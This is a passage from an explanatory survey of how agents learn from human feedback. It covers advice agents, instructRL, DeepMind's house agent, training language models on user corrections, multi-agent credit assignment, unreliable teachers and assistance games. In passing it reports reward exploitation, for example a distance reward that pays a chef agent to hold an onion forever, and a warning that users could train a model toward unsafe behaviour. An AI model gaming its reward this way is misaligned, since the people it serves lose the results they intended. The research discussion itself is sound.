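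Sumers and colleagues also let agents continue learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, an agent with no advice scored 12.14 points less than it would have by always picking the best mushroom. An agent that took the guide's remarks literally fell short by 10.23 points, and one that reasoned about the guide's purpose fell short by 9.55. The setting is simple, since each choice stands alone and the agent already knows what every word refers to. Still, the results suggest that "fetch the onions" works well when the cook is standing beside the robot, but that a cook about to leave for an hour should explain what matters.

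### Advice or criticism

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared instructions with evaluations from live teachers. In the study, 24 people each trained two agents by voice to rescue an injured person from a simulated building with a radiation leak. One agent took the instructions "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other took praise and criticism in any words, which software sorted into positive and negative. This second agent used Policy Shaping, the method of Griffith and colleagues that treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. Both agents also learned from the game's reward with the same algorithm. About half the participants started with each agent.

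When the person says "right", the advice agent goes right for a set number of steps and then returns to choosing for itself. It stores the advice for every square it crosses and follows it again on later visits, unless the person gives new advice there. In a simulation where advice lasted five steps, the agent needed only "down" and "right" to complete the rescue in 10 steps on its first attempt. With four pieces of advice, it took a 12-step route that avoided the radiation. That route earned 100 points instead of 102, so an agent that only maximised reward would eventually have abandoned it. The advice agent kept to it because stored advice overrides what it learns from reward.

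With human teachers, the advice agent earned more reward, took fewer steps and needed less training time than the other agent, although people spoke to both about equally often. People also found the advice agent less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input, and better at doing the task as they intended.

The study compares two ways of responding as well as two kinds of input, so it doesn't prove that advice is better than criticism in general. The advice agent always obeyed immediately, while the other weighed each comment against its own experience. The participants' explanations suggest that how the agent responded mattered a great deal. They were frustrated when they felt powerless or when the agent didn't immediately act on what they said, and they didn't mention reward or training time. An agent that always obeys also keeps following bad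 advice until somebody corrects it.

Storing advice by location works on a grid because the agent returns to the same squares, but in a real kitchen no situation repeats exactly. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) describes an earlier method that sorts situations into groups and reuses advice within each group. For a household robot with a camera, that method used only four groups, so very different situations could share the same advice.

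The paper's own method uses a neural network to compress the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. When no new advice is available, the agent looks for stored lists similar to the current one and reuses the advice stored with them if the closest matches largely agree. It does so 80% of the time at first and less often as it learns. This sped up early learning, especially in complex tasks and when the agent couldn't observe everything. But the advisers were trained neural networks that offered advice half the time and were right 90% or 100% of the time. People would be less consistent and might phrase the same advice differently each time.

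### Agreeing on a convention

An instruction can also settle how two partners will work together before they begin. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces instructRL, a method for tasks in which several conventions work equally well but people expect a particular one.

A person first writes an instruction. A language model receives it, along with a short description of what the partner has just done, and estimates how well each possible action fits. These estimates form a *prior*, p, which is a set of probabilities that favours some actions before learning begins. The agent then learns from the game's reward, but chooses the action with the highest

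Q(s, a) + λ log p(a)

where Q(s, a) is the action value and λ sets how much the instruction counts. For algorithms that adjust a policy π directly, the agent maximises

expected return − λ × KL(π ‖ p)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the prior.

Suppose fetching an onion and fetching a plate are both worth 10, and the instruction leads the language model to give the onion a probability of 0.9 and the plate 0.1. With λ at 0.25, the onion scores 10 + 0.25 × log 0.9 = 9.97 and the plate 10 + 0.25 × log 0.1 = 9.42, so the robot fetches the onion. If the plate were worth 11, it would score 10.42, and the robot would fetch it despite the instruction. With a small λ, the instruction therefore settles ties but doesn't override large differences in reward.

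Hu and Sadigh first tried this on a game in which Alice can see which of five numbered balls are worth picking up but can only say a number to Bob, who is blindfolded. Any shared code works, and ordinary learning produces arbitrary ones. When Bob was instructed to select the same number as his partner, all ten training runs led to the same natural code, in which Bob picked up the ball Alice named and stopped when she repeated a number. The language model could not determine when Bob should stop, so he had to learn that from the reward.

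A later experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or number, and a pair needs to agree what each kind of hint means. One agent's instruction was to play the cards its partner identified by colour, and the other's was to play those identified by number. Each agent learned the intended convention. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points out of 25, compared with 24.0 for an agent without an instruction.

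Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the player had not seen the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the player had seen the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The agent's training made no clear difference until the person knew what the agent had learned to do. No one in the experiment read a description of the uninstructed agent's habits, so the results can't separate the benefit of the instruction from the benefit of having any explanation. However, that agent's habits would have been harder to explain in a sentence because it mixed colour and number hints.

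InstructRL builds the convention into the policy during training, so a person can't change it halfway through a game. Adding the prior to an agent after training made it play worse with copies of itself and hardly improved its play with instructed agents. M3HF, a later method, takes in people's comments between phases of training. The Overcooked programs that Chirra and colleagues tested show that language models have also become much better players since 2023.

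### Following instructions in a virtual house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) built an agent that could take a new instruction at any time. The agent shared a simulated house with a person who asked it questions or gave it tasks, such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. No program could judge every request people might think of, so the reward had to come from people.

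The agent first learned to imitate recordings of two people playing together. Other people then watched recorded sessions and marked the moments when the player made progress towards the current goal or made a mistake. The team collected about 5.1 million marks from nearly 365,000 sessions.

Christiano and colleagues had asked people to choose between two clips, but two free-form conversations in different rooms are hard to compare. The DeepMind team compared moments within the same session instead. If someone marked progress between two moments, the reward model learned to give the later one a higher utility U, and if they marked a mistake, a lower one. It used the same Bradley-Terry formula as before. The reward for each step was the change in utility:

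rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

where xₜ is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t. As with potential-based shaping, the agent can't profit by picking up the tissue roll and dropping it again and again, provided that the model's utility really returns to its old level after each drop.

The agent practised by responding in its own way to recordings of what people had said and done. This required no live partner, but the recorded person couldn't answer a question or react to a mistake. In later live five-minute sessions, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time, just over nine tenths of the rate for human players. An agent trained only by imitation did worse. Agents trained on scripted rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people.

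The team also repeated the whole cycle of collecting sessions and retraining for one task, building towers. After two rounds, the agent scored higher than people at it. Improvements were smaller for answering questions than for moving things. The team warned that people tend to mark what looks good at the moment, which could discourage the agent from accepting a temporary setback that a longer plan requires.

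### Context and weights

An instruction to the DeepMind agent was part of its *context*, the information available to it when choosing its next action. The marks changed its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any instruction.

Language-model assistants work the same way. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the assistant can give a shorter answer because the complaint is now in its context. Its weights stay the same unless somebody trains it on the conversation. A new conversation starts without the complaint unless the system saved it and adds it to the new context.

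Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to move such corrections from context into weights. The model first answers as usual. The system then adds the user's reply to the context and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word, or part of a word, of its original answer. The training signal is

A = log [P(word, with the user's reply) / P(word, without it)]

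Suppose the assistant wrote "YES, water is wet", and the probability of continuing after "YES" was 0.6. With the complaint in its context, that probability falls to 0.03. The signal is log(0.03 / 0.6) ≈ −3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES", even when nobody has complained. The signal serves as an advantage for a single word, and the method needs no separate reward model.

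Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a broader comparison of answers. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on the broader comparison, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding questions. Unrelated replies had little effect because they barely changed how likely the original words were.

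The same method can adapt a model to one person. For a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, training on the user's replies worked at least as well as the usual alternative of describing the preference in the prompt. After 50 exchanges, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference reversed, the model's behaviour reversed too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could exploit this to train a model towards unsafe behaviour.

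Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used both the model's context and changes to its weights to learn from users. Their system rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply, and training makes the rewrite more likely than the original. It also summarises each user's past preferences and adds the summary to the model's context, both in training and in later use. In another experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong without giving the answer. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

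Real conversations contain plenty of corrections to learn from. In a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. In the Tetris and Mountain Car sessions, by contrast, nearly every trainer gave more praise than criticism. Chat users want a better answer and may have no reason to reply to a good one. Developers can also learn from which suggestions people accept or reject, but a rejection alone doesn't show what was wrong.

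In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant tries to anticipate corrections by predicting how the user would reply to a draft, and it can revise the draft before showing it. The user's actual reply provides a training target for the draft they see. For discarded drafts, a simulated user supplies the reply, so what the assistant learns depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

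### Which replies are worth learning from?

Some corrections belong only in the context. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that reply could give everyone vegan recipes. A language model classified only 47.9% of real corrections as useful for other people asking the same question.

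Studies disagree about how much even the general corrections help. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the usual tests miss some of the benefit because language models judge the answers. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, while a large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. But when the large model fixed an error only with feedback, a model judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. These models used the feedback in context, so the experiment does not show that training on it would help.

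Polite replies cause a different problem. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model shop online for simulated users. A separate model judged from the users' reactions which attempts seemed to have pleased them, and Kongsilp trained the shopping model on those attempts every night. The shopping model scored 13 out of 100 before any training and, with access to the true outcomes, reached about 62 within a week.

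With realistic reactions, three of five training runs collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each, the reader had mistaken one to three polite farewells for success. For example, one user warmly thanked the assistant for trying and left, although the assistant had bought nothing. Training on these failed attempts as if they had succeeded taught the model to stop buying.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. With it, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after the reader misread one farewell. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though nearly all their lessons were still correct. Kongsilp attributes their decline to too few lessons.

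Interpreting users' reactions more accurately did not help when users couldn't tell whether the assistant had succeeded. In a customer-service simulation, customers saw the conversation but not the database the assistant was supposed to change. The system that read their reactions interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures.

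## What changes when there are several agents or several teachers?

Suppose three robots run the kitchen together and, after a slow shift, the person in charge says "that went badly". Two robots chopped and carried well, but the third blocked the hatch. If the system gives all three a reward of −1, the first two learn to avoid what they did well. Each robot has to find out its own part in the failure, a problem called credit assignment between team members.

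In principle, each robot could work out its own effect from many team scores. Suppose each robot independently adds a point to the team's score in a good shift and subtracts one in a bad shift. To any one robot, its teammates' points are noise. A robot with ten teammates would need about ten times as many scores as a robot with one teammate to estimate its own effect as accurately, and few people would have the patience to give that many.

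Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* that a single judgement of the whole team is ambiguous when one agent helps and another hinders, because the two effects cancel. They therefore had a language model judge each agent separately. For each step, the model reads a description with one agent labelled "ego" and the rest "teammate", and judges whether the ego's action brought the team closer to its goal. They use these judgements to train a potential function for each agent, and the agent's reward is the change in its potential.

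The wording of the question put to the language model mattered. In one task, two agents had to press different switches to open a door. If each agent keeps reacting to where the other seems to be heading, both can keep changing course forever, or one can learn to do nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore told the language model to assume that the teammate would do the best thing for the team, so that each agent is rewarded for doing its own share. Agents with these rewards learned faster and scored higher than agents with hand-written individual rewards. However, no people gave feedback, and a person could hardly answer a separate question about every agent at every step.

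### From one remark to three rewards

*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets a person make one remark about the whole team and uses a language model to divide it among the agents. Its version of Overcooked has three simulated chefs who make salads on a seven-by-seven grid. Each chef sees only the five-by-five area around it. A correct salad earns 200 points.

After the chefs train for about 5,000 games, training pauses while a person watches recordings and comments in ordinary words, for example that the red chef should be responsible for the onion. GPT-4o, a language model, sorts the comment into messages for particular chefs and messages for everyone, then picks a reward template for each chef and fills in the blanks.

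| Template | What the chef receives | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Minus the distance between two things | "Red chef, get the onion" |
| Action | 1 for doing a named action | "Blue chef, do the chopping" |
| Status | 1 when an object is in a named condition | "Make sure the tomato gets chopped" |

Other templates penalise wasted time or combine several rewards. The chef learns from a weighted sum of the new reward, its task reward and any rewards from earlier remarks.

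Suppose the pool holds only the task reward, with a weight of 1, and the system adds the onion reward with a weight of 1/3. The system multiplies the old weight by a decay factor, say 0.9, then rescales both weights to add to 1. This leaves 0.73 for the task and 0.27 for the onion. After more training, the system checks whether the chefs earn more task reward than before the remark. If they do, it raises the onion weight by a fixed amount, say 0.1, to 0.37; otherwise, it lowers the weight to 0.17.

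The check is useful because the templates are crude. A chef with the distance reward earns the most by picking up the onion and never letting go. That would ruin the salad and lower the task score, so the weight on the onion reward would fall.

Wang and colleagues compared several versions in a kitchen divided by a counter, with a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
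| One round of feedback, at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Raw remarks turned directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| Language model assigns remarks and fills in templates | 68.7 |
| The same, with weights that depend on performance | 102.7 |

Assigning the remarks to the right chefs helped, and adjusting the weights helped even more. But the experiments used only three random seeds, and the paper reports a different score for the full method, 164.8, in another comparison with the same kitchen and recipe, without explaining the difference. The ranking of the versions is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

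The researchers also tested useless feedback by having a simulated commentator praise the chefs after each round for salads they had not made and say there was nothing to improve. These chefs ended up performing only slightly worse than chefs trained without any feedback. Wang and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that bad remarks can harm the team's performance only by a limited amount, however many there are. Their experiment is a mild test of this, because "nothing to improve" doesn't mislead the chefs about what to do, and confident advice to do the wrong job would have been harder to resist.

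Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, generated comments from the same recordings, but they helped little. They were suggestions such as improving coordination, which are hard to turn into a reward, whereas a person had noticed that the chefs were using the wrong vegetables.

The weights bring back some of the original problem. One remark can give each of the three chefs a new reward, but whether those rewards gain weight depends on a task reward that all three share. If the red chef's new reward helps a lot and the blue chef's does a little harm, the score rises and both gain weight. The check also only detects improvements that the task reward measures. A request to stop crowding someone at the cutting board would lose weight if it slowed down the salads, just as a cook's objection to a robot reaching across them stops affecting the robot when the cook's influence fades.

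In M3HF, a person coaches a team of cooking agents without taking part in the cooking. They comment at most five times over about 25,000 games, always on recordings. Someone cooking beside the agents would see only part of what they did. Wang and colleagues do not report how many people gave the feedback. They also tried the method in simulated five-a-side football, where the coach watched the first minute of play and gave advice such as running into space. The team won more often than teams trained by standard methods.

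### Which recordings should a person compare?

The coach could also choose the better of two recordings of the team, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies which recordings the comparisons have to include when the agents' choices affect one another.

The agents look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. In the game where two cooks each choose plan A, B or C, both choosing A is an equilibrium, because either cook would do worse by switching alone.

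A single agent can learn the best policy from data that covers only that policy, but Zhang and colleagues proved that data covering only an equilibrium is not enough for several agents. For example, if every recording of two cooks shows both following plan A, the learner can't tell what happens when one of them switches, so it can't tell whether A is stable. The data is enough if it also covers every change that one agent could make while the others stick to the equilibrium, which Zhang and colleagues call *unilateral coverage*.

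For the two cooks, this means five of the nine possible combinations: A with A, and the four in which one cook switches to B or C. The saving grows with the size of the team. Three cooks with ten plans each need only 28 of their 1,000 combinations. The theory still guarantees only something close to an equilibrium, which may not be the best one. Both cooks choosing C is also an equilibrium, but it earns them 4 points instead of 10.

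Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Overcooked with 960 recordings of programs at different levels of skill.

| Recordings in the data | Average return |
|---|---|
| Expert pairs only | 3.36 |
| Three quarters expert pairs, one quarter random play | 35.26 |
| Half expert pairs, one quarter an expert with a weaker partner, one quarter random play | 221.80 |
| Equal parts expert pairs, experts with weaker partners, weaker pairs and random play | 238.89 |

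Adding games in which one partner played well and the other less well improved performance the most. But the learner also needed a penalty for actions that were rare in the recordings. Without it, the return was zero even with the most varied data. In a game of tag that required precise movement, however, a high proportion of expert play mattered more than variety.

The researchers generated the preferences from the true scores with the Bradley-Terry formula instead of collecting them from people, so every choice depended on what the agents were supposed to learn. A person might prefer a recording for another reason, such as how busy the robots looked. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to data in which some preferences are corrupted. Its analysis starts from the stronger assumption that the recordings cover all kinds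 of behaviour well.

Training for kitchen robots should include recordings in which one robot makes a mistake while the others work properly, because a coach who sees only shifts that go smoothly can't teach the robots much about what each of them contributes.

### Guiding one agent at a time

The person can avoid much of the credit problem by taking over the agent that needs to change. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, tried this in a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders moved faster than the seekers, so the seekers had to cut them off or surround them. One person watched the game, chose a seeker whenever help seemed necessary, and clicked where it should go. The other seekers kept following a simple program that chased the nearest hider.

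The seekers learned by imitation, without reward. A neural network was first trained on thousands of games played by the simple program to predict the whole team's moves from one seeker's view. The researchers then froze most of the network and trained the rest on 40 minutes of play with human guidance.

In games with three seekers and three hiders, the simple program caught all the hiders in time in 36.4% of games, and the best trained team did so in 84.2%. With small wheeled robots, which had their own 45 minutes of guidance, the simple program succeeded in 11 of 20 games and the trained team in 16 of 20, a difference that could be due to luck with so few games.

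Human guidance accounted for only part of the improvement. A network that learned to predict a seeker's position several steps ahead, without human guidance, won 81.3% of simulated four-against-four games, compared with 48.7% for the simple program. Training that network on human guidance made no difference (80.7%). Guidance helped only when the network had already learned to predict what teammates would do. Ten minutes of guidance then raised success by 22% and 29% in two settings with two seekers, and 40 minutes raised it by 43% and 60%.

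These seekers also depended on knowing where their teammates were. Removing teammates' positions from the images lowered their success in the same two settings from 79% to 66% and from 56% to 48%. The network that had only learned to look ahead did no worse without those positions.

A joint verdict can still be useful when the person is judging something the agents do together. Verma and Acar (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, built a game in which two learning agents control cannons and can hardly ever destroy a spaceship alone. An agent's reward for a destroyed ship is

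20 × its share of the hits × (1 − the difference between the two shares)

If each agent scores half of the hits, both receive 10. If one scores three quarters, it receives 7.5 and the other 2.5. A volunteer watched a slowed-down version of the game and pressed a key when the agents were cooperating, which added 1 to the reward.

Agents that received this feedback in the first 60 of 150 games earned almost twice the average reward of agents that received none. Ten or twenty games of feedback made little difference. The evidence is limited because all the feedback came from one volunteer, and the versions with less feedback were earlier stages of the same training run. Still, the results suggest that a few encouraging remarks at the start may not be enough to establish a habit of cooperation.

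Guiding every agent may be impossible in a large team. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars at a busy junction. Nobody can instruct all of them at once, but telling one car to yield at the right moment might be enough, because the others will adapt to it.

The example of the cooks with three plans shows why this could work. Both cooks drift away from plan A when they learn separately. Suppose the person tells one cook to stick to plan A. The other then earns 10 from A, −20 from B and 0 from C, and quickly learns to choose A as well. Each cook's best choice depends on the other's, so fixing one cook's choice lets the other learn which plan is best.

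Liu and colleagues mainly want to choose between equilibria that are equally good for the task. For example, three robots might serve as many soups walking clockwise round the counter as anticlockwise, but the person prefers clockwise. An extra module gives one robot this preference as an additional goal, which it learns to pursue along with the shared task. The researchers report that the method worked in simple simulated worlds and in the card game Hanabi. It relies on the other agents adapting to the chosen robot's behaviour. A robot whose policy no longer changes might keep walking anticlockwise and bump into the chosen one.

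### An agent with 254 teachers

Several people in a kitchen can also teach the same robot. An early and unusually large case of shared teaching is *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001), a program that lived in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Cobot spent most of its time in a virtual living room with five to twenty people. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, proposing a topic, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it with a command. Hugging or spanking it also counted as reward or punishment, but with less weight.

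Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. That is about one response for every 20 actions. Most users gave little feedback, but a handful, whom the researchers called "parents", spent a lot of time training it.

Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate learner for each user and had it act on a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. If it had learned one set of action values from everybody's feedback, the parents would have decided how it treated everyone. Suppose one parent has given 90 rewards and punishments, and two other users have given five each. Cobot's policy for the parent starts a word game 80% of the time, and its policies for the other two users each do so 10% of the time. If all three are present and their policies count equally, Cobot starts a word game 33% of the time. If the policies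 were weighted by the amount of feedback each user had given, it would start one 73% of the time.

Separate learners also learned faster, because none of them needed to account for which of some 250 users were present. People could therefore see sooner that their feedback had an effect. Isbell and colleagues expected users to lose interest if this took too long.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, but this was not a reliable sign of failure, because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback and others grew bored with things they had once liked. The researchers therefore looked at individual users. Cobot had learned policies that matched the preferences of those who clearly favoured some actions, and its behaviour changed noticeably when its most dedicated trainers were around. Many other users showed no clear preference for it to learn. Some users also rewarded or punished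 Cobot's automatic replies, and the system wrongly credited that feedback to the last action it had chosen.

Learning a separate model for each teacher is still a good approach when people want different things. *LEMUR* (2026) tested it on a simulated running robot with two objectives and two teachers who weighted them differently. The weights started at 0.6 and 0.4 for one teacher and the reverse for the other, and went up to 0.9 and 0.1 in the most extreme test. At every level of disagreement, the learned behaviour earned over 90% of what an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards achieved, with random behaviour counted as zero. A single model of the average teacher would weight the two objectives equally, which neither teacher wanted. But separate models don't determine whose preferences a robot should follow when both teachers are present.

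### When teachers are wrong

Teachers may also disagree because some are mistaken. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each teacher a trust value, which the system learns along with the reward. The value should become positive for a reliable teacher, stay near zero for one who answers at random, and become negative for one who is systematically wrong. The system can then reverse the systematically wrong teacher's answers and learn from them too.

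The system may reverse the wrong teachers' answers. Suppose two cooks always pick the better of two recordings and a third always picks the worse. A system that has learned the correct reward will trust the first two and reverse the third cook's answers. A system that has learned the exact opposite reward can explain the same answers equally well by trusting the third cook and reversing the other two. According to the paper, the roles swap if the learned reward moves in the wrong direction. Starting with some trust in everyone would help when most teachers are right, but not when most share the same mistake.

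Teachers are likely to make the same mistakes when the task changes. In *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) had four simulated experts advise an agent on a grid where the goal kept moving. The voting method that produced the most agreement had the lowest success rate, 32.3%, while choosing an expert at random reached 34.5%. Confident experts' votes counted more, but an expert could be confident about a goal that had since moved.

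Suppose the plates have moved to a new shelf and only one of four cooks has noticed. The other three are 90% sure of the old shelf, and the fourth is 60% sure of the new one. A vote weighted by confidence favours the old shelf by 2.7 to 0.6, however often the robot asks. A robot that asks one cook at random gets the right answer a quarter of the time. In the experiment, the two methods differed by only about two percentage points, and neither did well. Across the tests, performance tended to be better when there was more disagreement, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

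A robot does better if it knows which teacher's knowledge is up to date. In an earlier experiment with moving goals, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) always sent the agent to the expert on the current goal, which improved its performance by 159% compared with learning alone. The advantage disappeared when experts were available or correct less than about 60% of the time. That threshold probably depends on how the experts failed, since a wrong expert always recommended the worst possible action. The system also received the current goal's location, which a robot in a changing kitchen would have to find out for itself.

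Judging teachers by results has its own problems. In a second experiment, all five experts taught the same goal, but the researchers had trained each with different rewards. The agent chose the expert with the highest total reward so far, and 93% of the time this was the one with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for caution, caused by the penalties that build up while the agent is still failing. That can't be the whole explanation, because another expert had both a larger reward for success and a smaller penalty per step. A rule based on running totals can also keep favoring an expert who gets ahead early, because being chosen more often gives that expert more chances to add to the total.

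An agent can also weigh whether a question is worth asking. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) presents algorithms that decide when to ask and which teacher to ask, given that teachers differ. These algorithms did better than simpler methods in tests on recommending research papers and on COVID-19 vaccine testing. A kitchen robot using this approach might ask a busy head chef only about things that nobody else knows, and ask whoever last put the plates away where to find them.

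## How does an agent learn from a person who is also doing the task?

A robot can learn what a chef wants by watching the chef cook, even when the chef is too busy to answer questions. If the chef takes an onion, the chef is probably making soup rather than salad. The robot can treat that action as evidence of the chef's goal, just as it would treat praise or an instruction, although the chef wasn't trying to teach anyone.

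Suppose the robot considers soup and salad equally likely. It also knows that the chef's next move would be to take an onion 80% of the time when making soup and 20% of the time when making salad. When the chef takes an onion, the probability of soup rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the chef's two choices are independent, a second onion would raise the probability to 0.94. The robot has to decide when the probability is high enough to start cooking. The chef, knowing that the robot is watching, may also choose a move that makes the dish more obvious.

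### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that covers both decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. The model makes this cooperative by treating the person as a player who can help. Researchers now usually call the model an *assistance game*.

An assistance game is a Markov game in which the person and the robot share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ is the part of the goal that only the person knows. In the kitchen, θ is the dish the chef wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. After every step, each player sees what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected return, averaged over the dishes the chef might want.

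The robot's goal is always to increase the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees someone making coffee every morning. It should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. They also proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot only needs to track the current state and its probabilities for θ, which defines the person's reward.

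### Ask or act?

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for starting the right dish and loses 5 for starting the wrong one. It can also ask the chef first, which costs 1 point for the interruption and always gets a correct answer. If p is the probability of soup, starting the soup is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

on average, while asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

| What the robot has seen | Probability of soup | Start the soup | Ask first |
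|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 2.5 | 9 |
| One onion | 0.80 | 7 | 9 |
| Two onions | 0.94 | 9.1 | 9 |

Asking is better until p reaches 14/15, or about 93%. Nobody has to program the robot to be curious or cautious, because asking is better whenever the answer helps more than the interruption hurts.

The threshold depends on the chef's situation. After one onion, the robot should ask only if the question lowers the score by less than 3 points. If the chef is lifting a pan of hot oil and an interruption would lower the score by 4, the robot should start the soup instead. Asking is also less useful when the answers are unreliable. If the chef mishears the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking after one onion is worth 7.5 points, only slightly better than starting the soup.

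The robot could also wait for the chef's next move. After one onion, the probability that the next item is also an onion is 0.68. If it is, the robot would start the soup, for an average of 9.12 points, and if not, it would ask, for 9. Waiting is therefore worth an average of 9.08 points, so even a small penalty for delay makes it better to ask now.

### Why the person has a reason to teach

The chef also gains when the robot understands, because they share the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items and then a robot makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

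Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that they like both equally.

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
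| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Giving up 0.02 gains the team about 4 points. By the same calculation, "one of each" is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), although someone working alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A skilled demonstration isn't always the best way to teach an agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid, with a program acting as the teacher. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration also visited another good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that saw instructive demonstrations estimated the reward more accurately and earned more of it than robots that saw expert ones.

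Finding the best pair of policies takes a great deal of computation, because the person's best move depends on how the robot will interpret it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a person who wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one portion each of bread and meat, and two of tomatoes). At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one of the three ingredients or nothing. An earlier method considered every rule that could link the desired dish to the person's next action. With two dishes, there are 4² = 16 such rules, which gives 64 combinations with the robot's four actions, and with ten dishes there are over four million combinations.

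Malik and colleagues reduced this to the robot's four actions. The person already knows the goal, so the program can calculate the person's best response to each plan the robot might follow and ignore all other responses. This made larger games solvable. In those games, the simulated person sometimes took actions that were worse in themselves but signalled the goal more clearly, and the robot earned more reward because it learned faster. For instance, someone who wants soup might prepare the tomatoes first, because both possible dishes need bread and preparing it would not show which one they want.

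### Learning while working

Many systems separate learning what a person wants from acting on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued for a single policy that does both. One advantage is that the robot can start helping before it knows exactly what the person wants. If the person is making one of two dishes that both need bread and meat, the robot can prepare one portion of each ingredient while it waits to see whether the person reaches for a tomato, which would indicate the dish they want. A robot that had to learn the whole reward function first could not start preparing the food until then.

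A robot that learns first and acts later also can't ask once it has started. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a robot does best by acting on its average estimate of the reward. In the soup and salad example, a robot whose learning phase ended after one onion would start the soup and get an average of 7 points, while a robot that could still ask would get 9.

Combining the two jobs also helps the robot choose its questions. In an assistance game, a question has value only if the answer could change what the robot does. A robot that instead tries to learn the reward function as accurately as possible might ask whether the chef prefers parsley or chives in a dish nobody has ordered.

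### When the robot misreads the person

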